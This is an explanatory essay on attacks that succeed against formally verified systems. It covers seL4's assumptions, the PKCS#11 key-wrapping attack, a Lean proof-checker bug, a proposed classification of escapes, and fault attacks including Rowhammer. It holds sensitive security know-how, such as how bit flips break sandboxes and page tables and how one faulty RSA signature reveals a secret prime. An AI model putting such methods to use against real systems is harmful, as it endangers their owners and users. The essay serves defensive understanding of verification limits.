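# Physical knowledge and knowledge of incentives in attacks that escaped verified models

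## What a security proof covers and how an attack can get around it

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system behaves as a precise written description requires. A proof covers every input the program might meet, whereas testing tries only some of them, and a separate program, the proof checker, checks each step. Engineers have used the method on operating systems, compilers, cryptographic software and the programs that hold money on blockchains. Attacks on verified systems still sometimes succeed, often even though the proof contains no mistake. In those cases, either a condition the proof assumed was false or the description left out something that mattered.

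### How the proofs of seL4 work

The best-documented case is seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that has full control of the hardware and isolates the programs running above it from each other. The developers of seL4, at the Australian research centre NICTA and the University of New South Wales, completed their first proof in 2009. *seL4: Formal Verification of an Operating-System Kernel* (Klein et al., 2010) reports that the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and that the proof took about 20 person-years.

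Verification starts from a specification, a precise statement of what the system must do or must never do. seL4's specification defines the permitted results of each request a program can make of the kernel, but not how the kernel must reach them. When several results are acceptable, it permits all of them. For example, the scheduler may pick any thread that is ready to run. The proof is about a verified model, which is a mathematical description of the system. seL4's model contains the kernel's C code, translated into logic, and a simplified description of the processor, the memory and the programs that call the kernel.

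The first theorem, functional correctness, links the code to the specification through a relation called refinement. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013), in *seL4: from General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement*, define it by comparing two machines, a concrete one C and an abstract one A. Let execution(M, s, t) be the set of observable states that machine M can reach from starting state s through the sequence of steps t. Then C refines A if, for every s and every t,

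execution(C, s, t) ⊆ execution(A, s, t).

In other words, the code can do nothing that the specification does not allow.

That alone does not make the kernel secure, since a specification can faithfully describe an insecure design. So the developers also proved security properties of the specification, and refinement carries these down to the code. One is integrity, which means that no program changes data without permission. *seL4 Enforces Integrity* (Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, 2011) represents a policy as a graph whose points are the components of a system and whose arrows are rights such as reading, writing or sending. The paper proves that every change resulting from a kernel call is one the policy permits, provided that the rights present in the kernel do not exceed the policy, the policy is well formed, and the kernel's internal bookkeeping is in order. Being well formed rules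 out, among other things, a policy that gives the running component complete control over another one. In the worked example, a device that switches one terminal between two networks, a small component called the router manager needs such control. The theorem therefore does not cover the router manager, and the designers have to check its behaviour separately.

Every security proof shows that a model has a property if certain assumptions hold. These assumptions, stated or unstated, must hold in the world for the proof to apply to the real system. Some appear in the theorem, such as the assumption that the policy is well-formed. Others concern whether the model matches the machine, and no theorem about the model can establish them.

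The assumptions include a threat model, which lists what an attacker is assumed to be able to do. For confidentiality, the property that no program reads or infers data without permission, Murray and colleagues assume that all programs that run after start-up are malicious and working together. The attacker knows the code and configuration of the whole system, and can run any instructions and make any kernel call. The model lets user programs do anything to the memory they can reach, so nobody has to guess what a program's author intends. But it also assumes that the machine is in a physically secure place, has one processor and runs on trusted hardware, and the proof does not cover measurements of time.

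### What the theorems depend on

The seL4 Foundation, which now looks after the kernel, publishes its assumptions in *What the Proofs Assume*. Functional correctness needs all of the following:

- **Hardware.** The processor and memory behave as the model predicts, within their operating conditions and free of tampering. A cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory is enough to break this.
- **Assembly code.** About 340 lines on ARM processors, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct.
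- **Hardware management.** The kernel handles the caches and the buffer for address translation correctly, and doing so has no effect on its behaviour.
- **Boot code.** About 1,200 lines bring the kernel into a consistent initial state. The theorem is about a kernel that is already running, so a bad start removes the ground it stands on.
- **Virtual memory.** The developers identified every condition under which the kernel's own view of memory stays stable. They proved the conditions they listed, but the proof checker could not tell them whether the list was complete.
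- **Direct memory access (DMA).** No device reads or writes memory without going through the processor, or any device that does so behaves itself.

The integrity and confidentiality proofs depend on every assumption in the list, because they apply to the code through the functional correctness proof. The list used to include the compiler, but the developers have since proved for some configurations that the machine code matches the C code, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted for those.

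A network card with direct memory access (DMA) could overwrite the kernel without going through the kernel's checks. The seL4 proofs assume this doesn't happen. Gerwin Klein, who co-wrote the proofs, explained on the project's mailing list that seL4 cannot in general prevent it, so whoever builds a system on seL4 has to validate the assumption. The builder can leave out such devices, trust them and their drivers, or add an IOMMU, a hardware unit through which the kernel controls what memory a device can access.

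For confidentiality, Murray and colleagues also require the system's builder to switch off all interrupts except the timer's, so device drivers must repeatedly check their devices for events. They require a spare copy of every access token that reaches from one partition of the system into another. The kernel destroys an object when its last token is deleted, so without the spare copy, a partition could learn something from what happens when it deletes its own token.

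The last assumption on the Foundation's list applies only to confidentiality, and it is that the model captures every channel through which information can flow. The Foundation writes, "We know this not to be the case." The theorem still holds, but it rules out leaks only through channels in the model. Those channels include the kernel's stored data but not timing, which attacks such as Spectre exploit.

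### Attacks that contradict a hypothesis

Jaeger and Hardin (2009) point out in *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* that a system may still be insecure after its developers have stated its security properties correctly and proved them with a sound tool. But "any attack has to contradict at least one of the hypotheses", they write, and they recommend this as a heuristic to anyone who wants to break a proved system. If the hypotheses together rule out an attack, that attack can work only if at least one of them is false.

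A security proof may rely on a hypothesis that nobody wrote down. Jaeger and Hardin give an example from PKCS#11, a standard interface for devices that store cryptographic keys. Such a device encrypts and decrypts messages for its owner but is meant to keep its keys secret. It can also export a key to another device, after encrypting ("wrapping") it with a second key. If a model treats encrypted messages and wrapped keys as different types of object, one can prove that no sequence of calls discloses a sensitive key. The proof is valid for the model, but in the real device both are just strings of bits. An attacker can therefore export key K wrapped under key W, submit the result as an ordinary encrypted message, and have the device decrypt it with W, which reveals K.

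Murray and van Oorschot (2018) argue in *BP: Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* that a proof is a deductive statement about a model, while a claim that a deployed system is secure is an inductive statement about the world. (Toby Murray is also the first author of seL4's confidentiality proof.) No observation can refute a sound proof. Rowhammer, an attack that changes memory cells without writing to them, defeats a verified system without making its theorem false, because the model assumes that only a write to a cell can change it.

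Murray and van Oorschot describe a proof as a guarantee that depends on its assumptions. It lets an evaluator ignore large parts of the code and concentrate on those assumptions. Proving is also useful in itself because it forces people to examine every part of a design. Proving the step from seL4's detailed design to its C code exposed 160 bugs, of which testing, early use and static analysis had caught only 16. Murray and van Oorschot sort the assumptions by who can do something about them. The builder of a system controls its configuration, such as whether interrupts are on. Defenders don't control the attacker's abilities, and the builder has to accept whether hardware performs to its specification as a fact about the domain. They leave open how much a proof is still worth once one assumption out of a long list has failed, and know of no way to measure it.

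They also disagree, in effect, with another of seL4's creators about how visible assumptions are. Heiser's *The seL4 Microkernel* (2020) holds that machine-checked reasoning makes unstated assumptions impossible, because a proof that needs one will fail. Murray and van Oorschot describe assumptions buried so deep inside formal models that even experts struggle to find them. Both can be right about the logic, since every premise the checker uses appears somewhere in the formal text. But anyone relying on a model also assumes, without stating it, that the model leaves out nothing relevant, and the checker cannot detect omissions.

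An episode from seL4's history supports Murray and van Oorschot. Murray and colleagues had warned in their paper on confidentiality that if someone ported the kernel to a processor with extra registers that the kernel never reads, and forgot to clear them when switching between partitions, the proof might still hold despite an obvious leak. Within a month of their writing this, Anna Lyons found such a leak on ARMv6, the platform for which the proof had been done. The kernel did not clear the load-exclusive monitor, a piece of processor state, so one program could conceivably have signalled to another from which it was supposed to be isolated. The model lacked this state because the kernel did not use it.

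### What counts as an escape

An escape is an attack that succeeds even though the proof is valid, either because an assumption is false or because nobody specified a property that the system needed. In the PKCS#11 attack and the load-exclusive leak, an assumption was false. Jaeger and Hardin's remark does not cover missing properties, because it presupposes that the team has stated its security properties correctly. If the team has not, an attack can succeed without contradicting the proof or its assumptions.

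Hillel Wayne's newsletter *Computer Things* describes a function named "inc" that subtracts one from a number. It is provably correct if the specification requires only that it take an integer and return an integer. In a more sinister example from Jaeger and Hardin, a login manager has an operation that returns the list of user accounts. The specification requires the right accounts, each exactly once, in any order. A malicious developer writes code that compares the administrator's password with a guess. If the password comes before the guess, the code returns the list in ascending order; otherwise, it uses descending order. Anyone who can vary the guess and call the operation repeatedly can soon work out the password. The code still satisfies its specification, which doesn't forbid the order of the list from depending on a secret.

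If the proof of a system's security is itself invalid, an attack on that system is not an escape, because there was no valid proof to escape. An error in a proof checker can let such a proof through. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, a short text that the proof checker Lean appeared to accept. It exploited a bug in a Lean function that cuts a piece out of a string. For a piece at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gives the empty string, but the compiled version returned the entire original. Together, these results could be used to prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. Lean's developers fixed the bug within days, and Lean's list of the axioms behind the "theorem" did show that the argument relied on trusting the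 compiler. An ordinary bug in code that nobody has proved anything about is not an escape either. The Foundation reports in *seL4 Proofs* that people have found defects in unverified versions of the kernel, such as the one for several processors.

The same page reports that, in the verified versions, no functional defect has turned up since 2009 in the code that the proof covers, but small ones have turned up in every class of code or hardware that the proof assumes is correct. The Foundation is describing its own product, though an outsider's test of another program had much the same result. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes an April 2026 test in which an AI agent attacked lean-zip, a compression program that other AI agents had written and verified. One of the program's main theorems is that decompressing any compressed data of less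 than a gigabyte gives back the original. More than 105 million trial runs produced no memory error in the verified code, but they did produce one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes. When n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number the machine can hold, that sum wraps round to 23, and the program then tries to read a vast amount of data into a 23-byte space.

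The agent's other discovery was a flaw in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files. A 156-byte file with a stated content size of several exabytes made the program try to allocate that much memory and crash. No theorem covered this part. It seems fairer to count the flaw as an escape than as an ordinary bug in unverified code, because people knew lean-zip as a program verified from end to end, and any user would have expected it not to crash on a hostile file.

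Understanding compilers, caches and file headers takes engineering knowledge, but Klein and colleagues noted from the start that "security is a whole-system question, including the system's human components". Some AI safety researchers propose building AI systems that know science and engineering but do not model people. How much such a system could help defenders foresee attacks that escape a verified model depends on the kind of knowledge those attacks have required so far.

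## Sorting attacks by the knowledge needed to foresee them

The knowledge needed to foresee an escape varies widely. An electrical engineer might spot a false assumption about memory chips, but only someone who knows the accountants can spot a false assumption about whom they trust.

This suggests sorting escapes by the smallest body of knowledge that would have let a defender identify the broken assumption in advance.

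The rule includes the word "smallest" because a defender who knew everything could foresee every escape. If knowledge of electronics alone is enough to foresee an escape, it counts as physical, even if someone who understood the attacker's character might also have foreseen it. Naming an assumption means stating it precisely enough to test or design around, so "the hardware might misbehave" doesn't count. If the specification left out a property that the system needed, the defender has to name that property instead. The defender can also read the specification, the code and the proof, so an escape that is visible from those alone requires no further knowledge and falls outside the three kinds defined below.

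### Discovering an attack, carrying it out and foreseeing it

Suppose a verified controller for a bank vault keeps its key in ordinary memory and erases it by cutting the power. Its developers have proved that nobody can read the key after shutdown, assuming that memory without power is empty. But memory chips lose their contents gradually, and more slowly when cold, so a thief who chills the chip before shutdown can read the key afterwards.

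The rule classifies an attack by the knowledge a defender needs to foresee it. This escape is physical because foreseeing it requires knowing how memory chips hold their charge. A repair technician might have discovered it by accident without understanding why it happened, and a thief could carry it out with cooling spray, a set of instructions and perhaps the ability to talk their way past a guard, but neither fact changes the classification.

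Smartcard certifiers already separate discovering an attack from carrying it out. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft document for the European Union's cybersecurity certification scheme, scores the difficulty of an attack in two phases: "identification", which is creating the attack and demonstrating it, and "exploitation", which is repeating it on another card. Evaluators assume that a different attacker repeats it, using a script that gives details such as when and where to disturb the chip. Work that takes between a week and a month scores 3 points in identification and 6 in exploitation, and evaluators add the scores for the two phases together.

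This system has no score for foreseeing an attack, which can take much less than identification. The vault's designer could write down the assumption "the key is gone once the power is off" and doubt it without building the attack.

### Three kinds of knowledge

Physical knowledge is knowledge of how devices behave, including their circuits, memory, timing and power. The vault is an example.

Payoff knowledge is knowledge of what each reachable outcome is worth and what it costs to reach. Suppose an online shop gives 10 tokens to every new account and charges 1 token to open one. Its developers have proved that no account can collect the bonus twice, but they assumed that each customer would have one account. Someone opens 1,000 accounts and makes a profit of 9,000 tokens. With a bonus *b*, an opening cost *c* and *n* accounts, the profit is *n*(*b* − *c*), which is positive whenever *b*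 is greater than *c*. A defender could have found *b* and *c* in the shop's own rules, without knowing who would carry out the attack.

Knowledge of minds is knowledge of what particular people or groups believe, trust, overlook and will do. Suppose a firm's payment system provably releases money only after two managers have approved the payment. The junior manager approves whatever the senior one has approved, because they have worked together for twenty years. A thief who fools the senior manager therefore gets both approvals. The firm assumed that the two approvals were independent, and a defender could not have learned otherwise from the code, the hardware or the account balances.

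A cautious defender might have named that assumption anyway, by supposing that a manager might approve anything the system allows. This worst-case view of people requires no prediction of what anyone will do. But if both managers might approve anything, requiring two approvals gives no protection against theft. The firm then has to add a limit that doesn't depend on people, or decide which people it can rely on, and that decision takes knowledge of minds.

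### Why incentives need two categories

The shop's bonus and the manager's trust are both matters of incentive in everyday language, but they belong in separate categories because a defender can calculate the profit and can't calculate the trust.

The calculation is easiest for smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain, because their code and balances are usually public. Let *s* be the current state of the contracts and *a* a sequence of calls to them. Let *T*(*s*, *a*) be the state those calls lead to, *V* the value of the attacker's holdings at given prices, and *c*(*a*) the fees. The attacker's profit is

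*V*(*T*(*s*, *a*)) − *V*(*s*) − *c*(*a*).

A computer can calculate this for any particular sequence and search for sequences that make it positive, although the number of sequences is enormous. *Clockwork Finance* (2021), a paper on automating such analysis, argues for stating the security properties of financial contracts in economic terms, since many attacks on them profit from an inefficiency in an unexpected way.

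*SoK* (2021), a survey of decentralised finance (financial services that run on smart contracts), divides exploits by whether anyone has time to react. A technical exploit is atomic, meaning either all of its steps take effect or none do, so an attacker whose attempt fails loses only the transaction fee. An economic exploit takes time. The attacker pays costs up front, may fail, and may misjudge the market's response.

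For example, a contract might take an asset's price from a single trading pool. If it uses the current price, an attacker can distort the price, exploit the contract and restore the price, all in one transaction. If it uses an average over time, the attacker has to keep the price distorted while other people can trade against it. According to the survey, "markets and agents may react to such attacks in unpredictable ways".

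This distinction is close to the one between knowledge of payoffs and knowledge of minds, but not identical to it. A defender can sometimes calculate the outcome of a slow exploit by assuming that the other traders are rational. *SoK* defines a rational agent as one that never plays a strictly dominated strategy, meaning one that pays less than some alternative whatever everyone else does. If that assumption is enough to determine what the traders will do, the defender needs to know only their payoffs.

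Knowing everyone's incentives sometimes isn't enough to foresee an attack, even when everyone is rational. A price oracle is a feed that tells a smart contract the price of an asset, and some oracles set the price by a vote. Each voter puts down a deposit and risks losing it by voting differently from the consensus. When the true price is 100, a voter does best to report 100 if all the others do, but 130 if all the others report 130. The rules determine every payoff but not the price the voters settle on, because each voter's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do. To predict that price, a defender also has to know something about the voters.

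### Other ways of dividing attacks

Threat modelling usually separates what an attacker can do from what the attacker wants. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), from the US standards institute NIST, has organisations rate an adversary's capability, intent and targeting, each from very low to very high, and use the ratings to estimate how likely an attack is. *How Do You Assess Your Organization's Cyber Threat Level?*, by Bodeau, Fabius-Greene and Graubart, uses the same three headings and notes that many adversaries show a mixture of levels across them.

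These ratings help a defender decide how worried to be, but they don't identify which assumption will break, since either a hardware laboratory or a talent for impersonation could earn an adversary a high capability rating. Knowledge of people appears mainly under targeting, where the top rating describes an adversary who, among other things, studies specific employees. NIST says that knowing an adversary's intent and targeting helps an organisation narrow down the events it should consider, so motive is useful for choosing among assumptions already named.

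*The Third Wave of Network Attacks* (Schneier, 2000) uses an older division, borrowed from Martin Libicki, that more closely resembles the three kinds of knowledge. Physical attacks target computers, wires and electronics, syntactic attacks target the operating logic of computers and networks, and semantic attacks target the way people assign meaning to content. This division sorts attacks by target and has no category for payoffs. Schneier also counts feeding false data to a computer as a semantic attack, and points out that a computer can't look for corroboration as a person would. Sorting by the knowledge needed to foresee an attack may put fooling a reader and fooling a program in different categories, because foreseeing that a false report will deceive investors requires knowledge of minds, while foreseeing that a false price will make a contract pay out too much requires only the contract's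 rules and some arithmetic.

*Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) gives nine reasons why nobody can guarantee the security of a sufficiently large software system.

| Group | Challenge | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Properties | Unknown unknowns | Nobody has recognised a property that the system needs |
| Properties | Operationalisation | The precise definition of a property misses some violations of it |
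| Reasoning system | Assumptions | Something the analysis takes for granted is false of the running system |
| Reasoning system | Abstractions | The attack happens at a level of detail that the model leaves out |
| Reasoning system | Non-universal claims | The analysis, such as testing, covers only some of the program's possible runs |
| Reasoning system | Fundamental limits | No method can answer every question about every program |
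| Sociotechnical | Infinite regress of trust | The system depends on tools, hardware and people that may themselves be unsafe |
| Sociotechnical | Competing points of view | Speed, cost or convenience wins out over security |
| Sociotechnical | Security as a function of incentive | The system looks secure because nobody has yet had a reason to attack it |

Böhme's list groups attacks by where the gap in a guarantee lies, and attacks in the same category can require different kinds of knowledge to foresee. The regress of trust, for example, covers both faulty hardware and project maintainers who accept code from a malicious contributor. Conversely, Böhme files the Spectre leak in seL4 under unknown unknowns and Rowhammer under abstractions, but a defender would have needed physical knowledge to foresee either.

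The incentive in Böhme's "security as a function of incentive" is the incentive to look for flaws, which is different from knowledge of payoffs. For several years hackers needed only a few weeks to jailbreak each new iPhone, that is, to remove Apple's restrictions, because there was a large market for jailbreaks. Apple's defences gradually raised the cost. Being able to read and write the phone's kernel memory had once been enough for a jailbreak, but by about 2022 it was only the first step. Brokers were paying $2.5 million to $3 million for a full set of exploits that gave lasting control of a phone.

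Prices like these help predict whether anyone will search for a flaw, but a defender can't use them to identify the flaw. Payoff knowledge is about gains that the system's own rules create, such as the shop's 9 tokens per account.

### Whether every attack needs knowledge of incentives

One objection to the rule is that every attack has a goal. If so, nobody can foresee an attack without knowing what attackers want, and no escape is purely physical.

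But the specification already contains the attacker's goal in a general form. Böhme describes a secure system as one in which attackers cannot read what they shouldn't, write what they shouldn't or disturb the service for others. Whoever writes a specification that forbids anyone to read the vault's key already assumes that someone may want to read it. The defender doesn't have to know whether the thief is after money or revenge. Seeing that cold memory keeps its contents requires knowledge of memory chips, but no knowledge of thieves beyond what is in the specification.

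The objection is stronger for the shop, whose specification didn't mention profit. Its developers could have added a general goal of that kind. *SoK* calls a protocol technically secure if no attacker can atomically exploit it at the expense of value that the protocol or its users hold. But a defender would still have to work through prices and balances to check whether the shop meets that goal.

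Someone also has to decide which gains count as attacks. *Clockwork Finance* notes that a security failure can be hard to distinguish from arbitrage, which means profiting from price differences. Many trading pools rely on arbitrage to correct their prices, so a specification that banned all profit would stop them from working normally.

Some attackers don't want profit. *SoK* mentions one who will pay a moderate amount to shut a system down. A defender can calculate what a shutdown would cost the attacker from the system's rules, and this is payoff knowledge. The defender can identify the weakness without knowing whether anyone dislikes the system enough to pay, which would require knowledge of people's motives.

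### Hindsight

Hindsight can also make the assumption an attack broke seem easier to name than it was. Böhme accepts that some program behaviours are security flaws only in hindsight. After thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* listed control failures that threat modeling might have revealed. Trail of Bits acknowledges in a footnote that it was extrapolating from outside Bybit and that some of its example findings may be wrong about the exchange's practices.

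Patent examiners have a similar problem when they judge whether an invention would have been obvious before anyone had made it. *Chapter VII* of the European Patent Office's guidelines for examiners warns that once someone has formulated a new idea, it is often possible to show how a series of apparently easy steps might have led to it. It adds that examiners already know the invention when they search for earlier documents. Under the office's "could-would" approach, an invention is obvious only if earlier teaching would have prompted a skilled person to arrive at it, not merely if they could have done so.

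A similar test works for escapes, using only records that predate both the attack and its publication. At least one of those records must name the assumption and give a reason to doubt it, or contain something that would have prompted a competent defender to do so. The kind of knowledge that record draws on determines how the escape is sorted. If no such record exists, the escape stays unsorted, even if it seems obvious in hindsight.

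The load-exclusive leak in seL4 passes this test because Murray and colleagues' written warning came before the discovery and drew on how processors behave. An analysis written afterwards, like the one about Bybit, can't serve as an earlier record, though it can suggest where to look for one.

The test doesn't remove hindsight completely. Whoever searches the old records knows which warning to look for, and can easily overlook warnings that no attack followed. A dated warning is good evidence that a certain kind of knowledge was enough to name the assumption, but weaker evidence that a defender with hundreds of warnings to consider would have acted on that one.

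A system's threat model is a poor guide to what people knew when they wrote it. Gruss argues in *Every Threat Model is Wrong* that threat models don't simply reflect knowledge, because "often, we want to ignore the problem". Many still leave out hardware faults such as Rowhammer, which researchers have known about for years. When researchers report attacks on processors meant to protect a program from its own operating system, vendors sometimes reply that the attack is outside the threat model. The search for dated records therefore has to include research papers, bug reports and public warnings as well as the developers' own documents.

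## Rowhammer and fault injection: when hardware breaks the assumption of correct execution

Most proofs about software assume that memory keeps what a program writes to it and that the processor carries out the instructions it receives. seL4's developers list this assumption, but much software relies on it without anyone having stated it. For memory, it amounts to two equations. Let *m*(*x*) be the value at location *x*, and let *m*[*x* ↦ *v*] be the contents of memory after a program stores *v* at *x*. Then

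*m*[*x* ↦ *v*](*x*) = *v*, and *m*[*x* ↦ *v*](*y*) = *m*(*y*) for every other location *y*.

In words, a stored value stays where the program put it, and storing it changes nothing else. Reading changes nothing at all.

Yuce, Schaumont and Witteman (2018), in *Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software*, split the assumption of correct execution into levels. The programmer assumes that the processor receives the right instructions and executes each one correctly. That requires circuits to reach the right voltages in time, which requires normal temperature, power supply and electromagnetic surroundings. An attacker can cause a fault, meaning a physical error in the computation, by disturbing any of these levels. For example, a signal has to get through a circuit before the next tick of the clock. An attacker can make the tick come early, or slow the signal by lowering the supply voltage. Either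 can make the chip store a value that isn't final yet.

### Heating memory to defeat a type system

The Java virtual machine, which runs Java programs, can run untrusted code in the same memory as trusted code. It keeps them apart with a type system, a set of rules about what kind of object each variable may refer to. A checker rejects any program that could break these rules before it runs. Researchers had proved this type system sound, partly with machine-checked proofs. In *Using Memory Errors to Attack a Virtual Machine*, Govindavajhala and Appel (2003) pointed out that all of these proofs rest on the axiom that "the computer faithfully executes its specified instruction set", and then violated that axiom.

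They wrote a Java program that passes the check and is harmless as long as memory works. It creates one object of type A and many of type B, and fills most of memory with references to the A object. A reference is an address, so flipping one of its bits produces an address that differs by a power of two. The program arranges its objects so that following the altered reference will probably produce a value of the wrong type. It can then refer to the same place under two different types, which lets it read or write any address.

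The chance of success depends on how much of memory the references fill. Suppose there are *N* objects of *s* words each, including a header of *h* words, in a machine with *P* bytes of physical memory. The program can exploit roughly this fraction of single-bit errors:

*N*(*s* − *h*) log₂(*Ns*) / 8*P*.

Here *N*(*s* − *h*) is the number of references, log₂(*Ns*) is the number of bits in each reference that are useful to flip, and 8*P* is the number of bits in the machine. For IBM's virtual machine on a computer with 128 megabytes of memory, the formula predicts 32%. Govindavajhala and Appel used software to flip a random bit in each of 3,032 trials, and their program took control in 998 (33%). About 400 trials ended in a crash. An attacker who waits for errors would therefore have about a 71% chance of taking control before the machine crashed.

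To produce real errors, they opened a desktop computer and shone a 50-watt spotlight on its memory chips. Between 80 and 100 °C, the chips began to make isolated, random errors. In about 15 trials against IBM's virtual machine, the success rate was roughly the predicted 71%, and the attack also worked on Sun's. Fifteen trials are too few to establish the rate precisely, but one success was enough to show that the premise of correct execution had failed, even though the soundness proofs were still valid.

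As a defence, Govindavajhala and Appel recommended error-correcting memory, which uses 72 bits to store every 64. They suggested that PC makers left it out because it would add about 3% to the cost of a machine, probably more than their profit on it. Predicting that choice takes some understanding of the PC business, but a defender can tell whether a machine has the extra bits just by checking its parts.

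### One faulty RSA signature

Govindavajhala and Appel cite Dan Boneh, Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton, who showed in 1997 that random hardware faults can also expose cryptographic keys. Their best-known example is RSA, a signature scheme whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring a large number.

An RSA signer publishes an exponent *e* and a number *N*, the product of two secret primes. A valid signature *s* on a message *m* satisfies *s*^*e* ≡ *m* (mod *N*), meaning that *s*^*e* and *m* leave the same remainder when divided by *N*. Only someone who knows the primes can easily find such an *s*. To save time, many signers compute *s* modulo each prime separately and combine the two results.

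Take *N* = 143 = 11 × 13, *e* = 7 and *m* = 5. The signer's private exponent is 103, which reduces to 3 for the prime 11 and to 7 for the prime 13. The two halves of the calculation are

5³ ≡ 4 (mod 11) and 5⁷ ≡ 8 (mod 13).

The signature is 125, the only number from 0 to 142 that leaves remainders of 4 and 8. Anyone can check it by confirming that 125⁷ ≡ 5 (mod 143).

Now suppose a fault changes the second half from 8 to 9. The signer combines 4 and 9 and publishes 48. Since the half for 11 is still correct, 48⁷ ≡ 5 (mod 11), and therefore 11 divides 48⁷ − 5. The half for 13 is wrong, and 13 doesn't divide 48⁷ − 5. The greatest common divisor therefore reveals one of the secret primes:

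gcd(48⁷ − 5, 143) = 11.

Dividing 143 by 11 gives the other prime, and with both primes the attacker can compute the private key. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, which makes factoring impractical, but a computer can still find a greatest common divisor almost instantly. The attacker doesn't need to know what the fault did, as long as it spoiled one half of the computation and left the other intact. An attacker who also has the correct signature can get the same prime from the difference between the two signatures, since gcd(125 − 48, 143) is also 11.

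A proof that the signing program always returns a valid signature would still hold after this attack, because the program as written returns 125. The proof's only false premise is that the processor computed both halves correctly. Given the fault, the rest of the attack is arithmetic that a defender can do from the specification of RSA alone. The arithmetic also suggests a defence, which is to check each signature before releasing it. Here 48⁷ ≡ 126 (mod 143), not 5, so the signer would discard the result.

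### How Rowhammer flips bits

Both of these attacks start with an error that the attacker has to cause from outside or wait for. In a Rowhammer attack, a program running on the machine causes the errors itself.

Computers keep most of their working data in DRAM (dynamic random-access memory). Each DRAM cell stores one bit as electrical charge in a tiny capacitor. The cells lie in rows, and each row has a control wire called a wordline. To read or write a cell, the memory controller must activate the whole row by raising the voltage on its wordline. The capacitors leak, so the controller also refreshes every row by restoring its charge, typically once every 64 milliseconds.

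Each activation also disturbs the neighbouring rows slightly and makes some of their cells leak charge faster. One activation does no harm, but if a program activates the same row often enough between two refreshes, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose enough charge to flip its bit.

Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014), in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, tested 129 DDR3 memory modules from three large manufacturers and found errors in 110, including all those made in 2012 or 2013. In the most fragile module, 139,000 activations between refreshes were enough to flip a bit, and about 1.1 million are possible in that time. As many as one cell in 1,700 was vulnerable.

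"Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them: An Experimental Study of DRAM Disturbance Errors" compared access patterns to confirm that the errors came from repeatedly opening and closing a row. Doing so caused errors in other rows, whether the program read or wrote in between. Opening the row once and reading or writing it many times before closing it caused none. The researchers could not examine the circuits directly, so they suggested three ways a wordline might drain nearby cells, including electromagnetic coupling with the next wordline. At least one major manufacturer confirmed these as potential causes.

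Kim and colleagues tested three modules ten times each and found that between 73% and 78% of the vulnerable cells failed every time, so an attacker can learn in advance which bits will flip. Most of the vulnerable cells were not the ones that leak fastest when left alone. Each module had about a million of those leaky cells, but only 700, 220 and 19 of them were also vulnerable to disturbance. Someone who knew how long undisturbed memory holds its charge could have foreseen the attack on the bank vault, but could not have used that knowledge to identify these cells.

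Kim and colleagues stated the broken assumption exactly. A read should not change data at any address, and a write should change data only at the address written. They also proposed a defence in which the controller, whenever it closes a row, refreshes one of the two neighbours with a small probability *p*. The chance that a particular neighbour gets no such refresh during *n* activations is

(1 − *p*/2)^*n*.

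With *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 100,000, this is about 2 in 10²². But the result depends heavily on how many activations a cell can withstand, and that number has fallen. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites measurements of 10,000 for DDR4 and 4,800 for LPDDR4, a memory type for mobile devices. With *n* = 4,800 and the same *p*, the neighbour would go without a refresh about 9% of the time.

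### From flipped bits to broken isolation

Kim and colleagues thought a malicious program might be able to take over a computer this way, but left that for future research. Seaborn and Dullien (2015) did it twice and published their work on the blog of Google's Project Zero security team.

Their first target was Native Client, a sandbox for running untrusted machine code. Before a program runs, a validator checks that it contains only permitted instructions. One permitted sequence makes every jump land on a safe boundary. A single flipped bit can make the jump use a different register, which lets the program jump into the middle of an instruction and run code the validator would have rejected. Seaborn and Dullien could exploit 13% of the possible flips in this sequence. The validator had judged the original bytes correctly, but Native Client also assumed, in their words, "that memory locations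 don't change without being written to".

The second attack gave an ordinary program control of a computer running Linux. An operating system uses page tables to record which physical memory each program may access. A flipped bit in a page table can give a program access to one of its own page tables, which the program can then edit to reach all of physical memory. seL4 also isolates programs with page tables, so its integrity theorem applies to a real machine only if those tables stay as the kernel wrote them.

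Seaborn and Dullien closed the hole in Native Client by forbidding an instruction that their attack needed. An operating system could not stop ordinary programs from using that instruction on the same processors, so the attack on Linux was harder to prevent.

### DDR5, graphics memory and peripherals

Memory makers responded with a defence called target row refresh, which tries to identify heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours. The makers keep the details secret. Lin and colleagues describe how attackers got round the defence on DDR4 by activating more rows than it could track or by activating rows when it wasn't sampling.

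DDR5, the next generation, at first seemed more resistant to Rowhammer. According to *TFL* (2026), a paper on corrupting language models with bit flips, the first attack on DDR5 succeeded on only one of ten modules. Later analyses traced the difference to memory controllers and built-in defences, and found that the memory cells were no more robust.

Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026), in *Phoenix*, worked out how DDR5 defences behave and flipped bits on all 15 devices they tested. These defences had fewer blind spots than their DDR4 predecessors, and the blind spots were spread over many refresh intervals, so an attack had to stay synchronised with the refreshes for much longer. The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025) reports that the attack took full control of a DDR5 computer with default settings in as little as 109 seconds. All 15 devices came from one manufacturer, according to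 SecurityWeek's *Rowhammer Attack Demonstrated Against DDR5*, so the success rate may not apply to other manufacturers' devices. Nobody can update memory chips that are already in use, but refreshing them three times as often stopped the flips on the test systems.

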